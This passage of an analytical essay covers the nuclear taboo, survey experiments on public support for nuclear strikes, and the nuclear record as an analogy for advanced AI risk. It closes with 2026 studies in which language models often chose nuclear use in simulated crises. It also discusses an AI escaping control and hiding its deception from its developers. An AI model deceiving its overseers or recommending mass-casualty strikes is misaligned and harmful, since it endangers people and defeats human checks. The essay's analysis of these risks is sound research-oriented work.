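A more sceptical account holds that leaders weighed the advantages and disadvantages of nuclear weapons as they would for any other weapon, and repeatedly found that the disadvantages were greater. This explanation doesn't require a taboo or a tradition. Nuclear weapons were often poorly suited to the military task. In Korea American commanders struggled to find suitable targets, the 1991 coalition was winning without nuclear weapons, and fallout could drift over friendly troops. A nuclear attack would also have set a precedent that other states might one day follow against the United States or its allies.

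The political scientist T. V. Paul takes a middle position in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He accepts that an informal norm restrains nuclear states, largely because using the bomb would ruin their reputations, but he thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. Nuclear states have always had plans to use their weapons, which they would not have drawn up if they found such use unthinkable. The strikes that Kissinger's aides planned against North Vietnam in 1969 fit Paul's description better than Tannenwald's.

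But the sceptical account relies partly on the others. States have reason to protect a precedent only if they would lose something by breaking it, and their reputations suffer only if others condemn the act. Tannenwald can fairly argue that the taboo made the political consequences of nuclear use so severe. Scholars still dispute whether leaders would accept those consequences for a large enough military advantage.

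New weapons could give practical importance to the question of why leaders have held back. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025), Colleen Larkin and Stacie Goddard warn that advanced precision weapons are changing deterrence and creating new risks. If leaders have held back because nuclear weapons were clumsy and killed too many civilians, small and accurate ones remove part of the reason, but accuracy should make no difference if the restraint comes from Schelling's line.

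### What people say they would accept

Since 2013, researchers have tested these ideas by asking members of the public to choose between nuclear and conventional strikes. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use. Respondents became much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Those who objected seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent. Both findings favour the sceptical account.

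Sagan and Valentino then designed a harder case, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In their 2015 survey, published as *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a representative sample of Americans read about an imaginary war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion and lose about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill about 100,000 civilians. A separate group read about a conventional air attack with the same death toll. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* gives the main results, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a later version of the experiment, conducted with 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024.

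| Survey | Strike on an Iranian city | American deaths if the ground war continues | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 20,000 | 56% |
| 2015 | Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 20,000 | 67% |
| 2024 | Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | Not mentioned | 13.8% |
| 2024 | Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 40,000 | 50% |
| 2024 | Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | Not mentioned | 14.8% |
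| 2024 | Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | 40,000 | 35.9% |

Each of the 2024 figures comes from about 200 people, so differences of a few points mean little. But support clearly rose with the number of soldiers at risk, which should not happen if people regard nuclear use as unthinkable. Even when only 100 American lives were at stake, more than 20% preferred using a nuclear weapon.

The 2015 comparison isolates the nuclear taboo better than any other figure in the table. When two groups considered the same number of deaths, calling the weapon nuclear reduced support by 11 percentage points, far too little to eliminate majority support. Readers of the study were disturbed mostly by the willingness to kill civilians by any means, which is a different problem from a weak nuclear taboo.

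In 2015, fewer Americans favored a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians than favored the invasion. But according to Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, at least 59% would have backed the president after any of the strikes. Approval of Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima fell from 85% just after the war to 45% in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. People may judge a past attack more strictly than one that would save soldiers now.

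Americans are not unusual in supporting nuclear use under some conditions. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) surveyed citizens of the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In each country, a majority or near majority would support nuclear use where it worked better than the conventional alternative, but support fell as the expected number of civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing and the British the least, with the French and Americans about level. An experiment described by its researcher in Lawfare, a site on national security law, found support of between 37% and 54% in the United States and India, even when another country used the bomb. None of the targets in its scenarios had nuclear weapons, so deterrence gave respondents little reason to oppose nuclear use.

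### Do voters bind presidents?

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thinks the surveys overstate public support for attacking civilians. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated a key question from the Iran study with variations. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. UMass Amherst reports that people were much less likely to approve the attack if they were first asked to think about law and ethics.

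A survey that offers the destruction of a city as one of two ordinary options may itself suggest that the option is acceptable. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, in *Breaking Bad?*, tested whether such surveys weaken people's sense of the rules. The worry is fair, but a president in a crisis would also receive a list of options, probably from officers rather than lawyers. In the 2024 experiment, adding a less deadly option raised total support for a nuclear attack from 27.6% to 40%. People who had considered only a strike that would kill two million could now also choose one that would kill 100,000, and many called it the better option. A military staff could unintentionally make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons in the same way.

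The scenarios also leave out people who would disagree. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no opinion in the Iran study, whereas foreign policy experts would probably object loudly to a real proposal.

Tannenwald had set out the basis for another reply years before these surveys. She looks for the taboo in diplomacy, law, military policy and leaders' private deliberations, as well as in public opinion, and she says that countries need not all have absorbed it equally. Voters could therefore be fairly relaxed about nuclear use while officials still found it unthinkable. But she also credits public pressure with much of the taboo's growth, and if the public no longer supplies that pressure, the taboo depends on a much smaller group of people.

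Sagan and Valentino conclude more narrowly that the public is unlikely to stop a president who is considering nuclear weapons in the middle of a war, according to Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*. That is hard to dispute, but their surveys can't show whether anyone else would stop the president.

### Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Iran

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 severely tested the explanations. Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on its territory back to Russia after the Cold War and could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. By the autumn Russian troops were retreating and President Putin was threatening nuclear use. In November the Washington think tank CNAS (2022) called the chance of nuclear use low, but possibly higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that American intelligence assessments at one point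 put the chance at 50%. Russia gave up the city of Kherson in November 2022 without using a nuclear weapon.

If the 50% estimate was right, Russia's non-use shows little about how strong anyone's inhibitions were, and it doesn't show which inhibition mattered. American officials had warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, so Putin had reason to fear retaliation from outside Ukraine. The military usefulness of nuclear weapons in the war is also disputed. A long front with scattered troops offers few targets worth a nuclear weapon, but a writer at the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money thinks Russia could have ended the war quickly with a limited nuclear campaign, and takes its restraint as a sign that the taboo still matters.

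In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked targets far inside each other's territory, in what Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* calls their most serious conflict of this century. Neither used a nuclear weapon, as both deterrence and the taboo would lead one to expect. The larger hope that nuclear weapons would prevent conventional attacks failed. In 2005 Schelling had feared that an emergency might invite one of the two countries to try "some limited experiment with the weapons". The fighting stopped after four days, which left little time for such an emergency to develop.

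On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapon. Fear of nuclear retaliation from Iran therefore can't explain why they fought with conventional weapons. But both attackers had powerful conventional air forces and little need for nuclear weapons, so the sceptical account explains their restraint just as well as the taboo does. The war resembles Sagan and Valentino's imaginary one in its combatants, but it would test their finding only if a president had faced thousands of American deaths and could have avoided them by using nuclear weapons.

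None of these conflicts led to the use of nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Eighty years on from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the world should not forget* (August 2025) described the attacks of 1945 as the only use of nuclear weapons, and that was still true in December 2026.

### Stronger than ever, or wearing away?

*Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever*, Carpenter's August 2025 article in Foreign Policy, made the optimistic case. In surveys by Carpenter's research lab, the share of Americans who think nuclear use violates international law has held at 83% since 2017. American troops and veterans are about as likely as other citizens to call an attack on a populated area unlawful. Only 31% of them think the president should be able to launch whenever he decides it is necessary. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the share who would allow nuclear use only in "extreme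 and limited circumstances" rose from 48% to 61%. Carpenter told UMass Amherst that nuclear threats seem, if anything, to increase the public's desire for stronger norms.

The figures for soldiers are the most useful, because a president who orders a strike needs other people to carry it out. But the paper's title overstates the findings. Opinion held steady at 83% rather than growing stronger. People can also think an act is illegal and still choose it to save their own side's soldiers, as the Iran surveys suggest many would. Only 21% of the troops and veterans said that nuclear weapons should never be used, though some of the others presumably had retaliation in mind, which the taboo on first use does not forbid.

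Public opinion elsewhere is similarly mixed. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* reports that in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, 85% of Central and Eastern Europeans said nuclear use could never be morally justified. It also describes an experiment its author ran in Israel, where respondents facing a threat to their own security showed high support for using the bomb.

The argument that the nuclear taboo has eroded rests mostly on what leaders say and do. CISAC's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* makes this argument. In 2007 Tannenwald wrote that major world leaders no longer talked about using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and she counted that silence as evidence for the taboo. Putin has since broken that silence. Chatham House also warns of misleading talk of "limited" nuclear war and the breakdown of nuclear diplomacy.

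E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* (2025) notes that in October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear tests after more than three decades. Schelling thought that tests mattered for the convention of non-use, and he knew of no better argument for a treaty banning them than that it would deepen the revulsion against nuclear weapons. If he was right, renewed testing could weaken the attitudes that protect the record of non-use even as that record grows longer.

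On the evidence so far, the nuclear taboo has held up better among citizens and soldiers than in leaders' rhetoric. This is less reassuring than the reverse would be, because leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the surveys suggest that many voters would forgive a leader who used them.

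## 2013 to 2026: the record as an argument about advanced AI

People who worry about advanced AI have long disagreed about what nuclear restraint shows. In an online discussion in 2013, one participant had expected far more nuclear war by then, and took its absence as a reason to think political leaders would handle AI well. The participant treated it as one general indicator among several, not as a direct analogy, and cautioned that leaders might handle AI about as well as anyone could and still fail.

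Others replied that almost destroying the world does not reflect well on anyone. They argued that junior officers such as Petrov deserved much of the credit, and that good sense like theirs would be unlikely to protect people from a hostile AI. They also doubted that leaders would understand AI's dangers. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, but a politician who thinks people can simply unplug a dangerous AI has no reason to be careful. The optimist expected scientists to persuade officials well before the danger arrived.

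The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled earlier dangers. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* presents his first findings. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Sinick thought the Cuban missile crisis counted against political elites even if the chance of all-out war was only 1%, because they ran that risk despite strong personal reasons to avoid such a war. He called this a guess based on a shallow investigation, but the reasoning is sound, since taking a risk can be unwise even when it turns out well.

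The essayist Gwern Branwen reads the whole history as a failure. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* describes a country that invents a revolutionary technology, uses it abroad with horrific results, and then lets an arms race begin. At the end Branwen reveals that the technology is nuclear fission. The mathematician John von Neumann had wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with destruction unless it let inspectors confirm it was not building a bomb. Although American leaders had seen what the bomb could do and experts thought they had a decade or more to act, they issued no ultimatum. The Soviet Union built its bomb in half the time the experts had predicted.

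Branwen warns that people who survive such a danger will play it down because they survived. When a commenter defended the leaders' inaction, Branwen answered that winning the lottery is no argument for playing it. But the commenters had a fair point about the ultimatum, since the United States would have had to inspect every possible rival indefinitely and destroy any that refused.

The parable's claim that governments did nothing meaningful also goes too far. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations after the war. Under the plan, an international organization would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

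### Not using and not building

Optimists draw different conclusions from this history. One commenter on the parable thought that people had shown they could live with a dangerous technology once it existed, and that the world had become safer even as more countries got the bomb. The optimist of 2013 concluded that disasters are less likely than informed people fear. Others conclude that leaders will restrain themselves when they recognize a shared danger.

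The failed forecasts give some reason to distrust confident predictions of doom. But a 10% estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is not a confident prediction of doom, and 81 years without nuclear war cannot refute such an estimate for a different technology.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who leads it, think there would be no second chance once somebody builds advanced AI. Their book's central claim is that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). Soares told the Carnegie Endowment that only a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research could prevent extinction. Kraus, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), is less convinced that the book proves its case.

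If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, non-use is the wrong precedent for the freeze they propose, because the nuclear powers still built tens of thousands of the weapons they refrained from using. The effort to stop more countries from getting the bomb is a closer precedent, and its results are mixed. The Baruch Plan failed, but there are fewer nuclear states today than Kennedy feared there would be by 1964. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. A freeze on AI would need that kind of agreement before anyone had built the AI it was meant to prevent.

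### A disaster that also hits its maker

Rohin Shah has a more hopeful view of leaders' incentives. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made an extremely rough guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who focus on the long-term future. In a more recent interview, Robert Wiblin introduces him as the head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

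Shah's main reason was that AI would improve gradually, which would let researchers correct problems as they appeared. He also rejected the comparison with mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. He said an AI catastrophe would harm whoever caused it.

A nuclear bomb hurts the country that drops it only if somebody retaliates, as would happen under mutually assured destruction. An AI that escaped control would hurt its makers without anyone retaliating, so they would have a reason for care that the first country with the bomb lacked. The race to build the bomb is therefore weak evidence that people would race to build something they expected to kill them.

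But the incentive works only on people who believe in the danger, and it doesn't stop someone from using an obedient AI to attack others. Even a developer who takes the risk seriously may go ahead. Suppose a company thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 10% chance. If the company expects to forestall the rival by finishing first, racing looks like the responsible choice, even though the company would be among the victims of a catastrophe. Shah thought such races were unlikely to become reckless, partly because he doubted that anyone would reach a point where they could say they had won.

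A reader of Asya Bergal's summary of the interview raised a different objection, that most of the harm from human extinction would fall on people outside the country that caused it. Even China or India would bear less than half of the losses to people now alive, and most countries would bear less than 1%. The reader concluded that governments would take some care, but far too little. Shah agreed and said that a properly cautious world would keep the risk below 1%. His optimistic estimate leaves a 10% chance of extinction, twice the median expert's estimate for a nuclear catastrophe before 2045.

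### What nuclear restraint had going for it

The nature of the weapon also helped nuclear restraint. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and somebody normally has to order it, which gives Schelling's convention a clear line. People use AI all day, and no comparable moment separates safe use from dangerous use. Shah mentioned a scenario in which people slowly hand the economy to AI systems until they have little say in it.

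Governments could still draw lines of their own. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That line could hold as Schelling's does, but it covers only one use of AI, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a state was keeping to it.

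Bombs also need scarce materials. Branwen points out that a bomb programme needs a lot of uranium ore, that some ways of enriching it take enormous amounts of electricity, and that aircraft can sample the air for traces of nuclear work. Nine states have the bomb after 81 years, whereas two of the 2026 experiments described below used AI models from nine companies between them, and anyone can download several of those models.

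Controlling advanced chips may be the best AI equivalent of controlling uranium. Hatz reports arguments that few companies can make the chips and that inspectors could verify an AI treaty by tracking them. This is the optimists' strongest practical proposal, but chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Controlling chips also does little about a trained model already released.

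Hiroshima showed the world what the bomb did before any country had enough bombs to destroy civilization. AI has had no equivalent demonstration, and governments do not agree about its risks, a point that recurs in the works Hatz reviews. Shah expects AI to fail in smaller ways first, and people to learn from those failures. He may be right, but even after Hiroshima the taboo against using nuclear weapons took years to develop, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

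Fear of retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can identify them. A missile usually reveals who launched it, but the source of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may stay hidden, and an AI that had escaped control would have no cities to threaten. Some strategists therefore want to deter the AI projects themselves. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each rival power could attack the other's AI infrastructure if the other tried to gain dominance through superintelligence. This is von Neumann's ultimatum, except that both sides make the threat. It might work, but nuclear non-use is poor evidence that it would, because the plan depends on leaders' willingness to attack.

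A person has to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and in 1962 and 1983 this left time, however little, for somebody to realize that an alarm was false. AI agents already carry out long tasks without asking a person to approve each step, and a system that had learned to deceive its makers could hide the danger from them. Shah thinks an AI that caused extinction would almost certainly have deceived people, but he expects developers to catch weaker systems deceiving people first. A colleague replied that developers might notice the deception and wrongly think they had fixed it, and that it would take only one person in charge of a large team to make this mistake. Shah hoped that shareholders, laws and the rest of the team would restrain such a person. These checks resemble the ones between Petrov's alarm and a launch order, but they work only if somebody uses them before the developer releases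 the system.

The largest difference is probably commercial. A country gives up almost nothing on an ordinary day by not starting a nuclear war, whereas forgoing advanced AI would mean losing useful products and the profits from them. Private companies also lead AI development, while governments controlled the bomb from the start.

In this respect AI is more like nuclear power, and the research on that comparison is fairly optimistic. Hatz describes proposals to require AI developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators must, and to report accidents and near misses. Customers and lawsuits also give companies reasons to make their products safe. But such pressures work best against harms that happen often. Sinick's account of the 2008 financial crisis describes confident officials who neglected unlikely disasters, and dangers that no agency considered its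 responsibility. Most of the people involved would have been better off without the crisis, but they did not prevent it.

Hatz thinks nuclear history is useful for AI policy despite these differences. She reviewed 43 works that look to it for lessons and found three main uses: borrowing concepts such as deterrence, learning from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and making radical ideas such as international control respectable enough to discuss. She adds that people can learn from a nuclear policy that would not suit AI by working out why it would not. Her argument is persuasive, although her search excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so it probably favoured authors who find the comparison fruitful. None of the three uses depends on believing that AI will turn out well because nuclear war did not happen.

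### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The nuclear taboo may not carry over to AI systems. This matters even if no government lets an AI launch a missile, because defence ministries are starting to use language models, whose advice could shape the options a leader sees. Three studies in 2026 tested how such models behave in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a list running from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, which it did once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes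 replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with one.

Payne concludes that the taboo was no obstacle to the models. He adds that a selection effect may make the taboo look stronger among humans than it is, though that effect is slight for limited attacks.

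Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

However, the answers were unstable. Asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy between nuclear states, which the study could not separate from bias.

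In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, but did not mention civilians or ethics. As in the wars against non-nuclear enemies, deterrence could not explain any restraint. Five of the models launched in at least two thirds of runs under every condition, even when their side was already winning easily.

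Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less readily, and its choice depended on the language. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese, and its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the morality of killing millions. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings influenced how the model reasons in Japanese, but no model mentioned Hiroshima, and nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the training data.

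GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's, and launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition in Touchent's. These percentages measure different things, but a model with a firm aversion to nuclear use would not vary this much. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since Payne and Touchent gave the models a contest to win. People also do things in board games that they would never do in life. Touchent used a game format because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, and those refusals are themselves a kind of restraint.

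None of these studies tested human experts on the same scenarios, so they cannot show whether the models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The closest comparison Jensen and colleagues cite is an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. That simulation offered no nuclear options.
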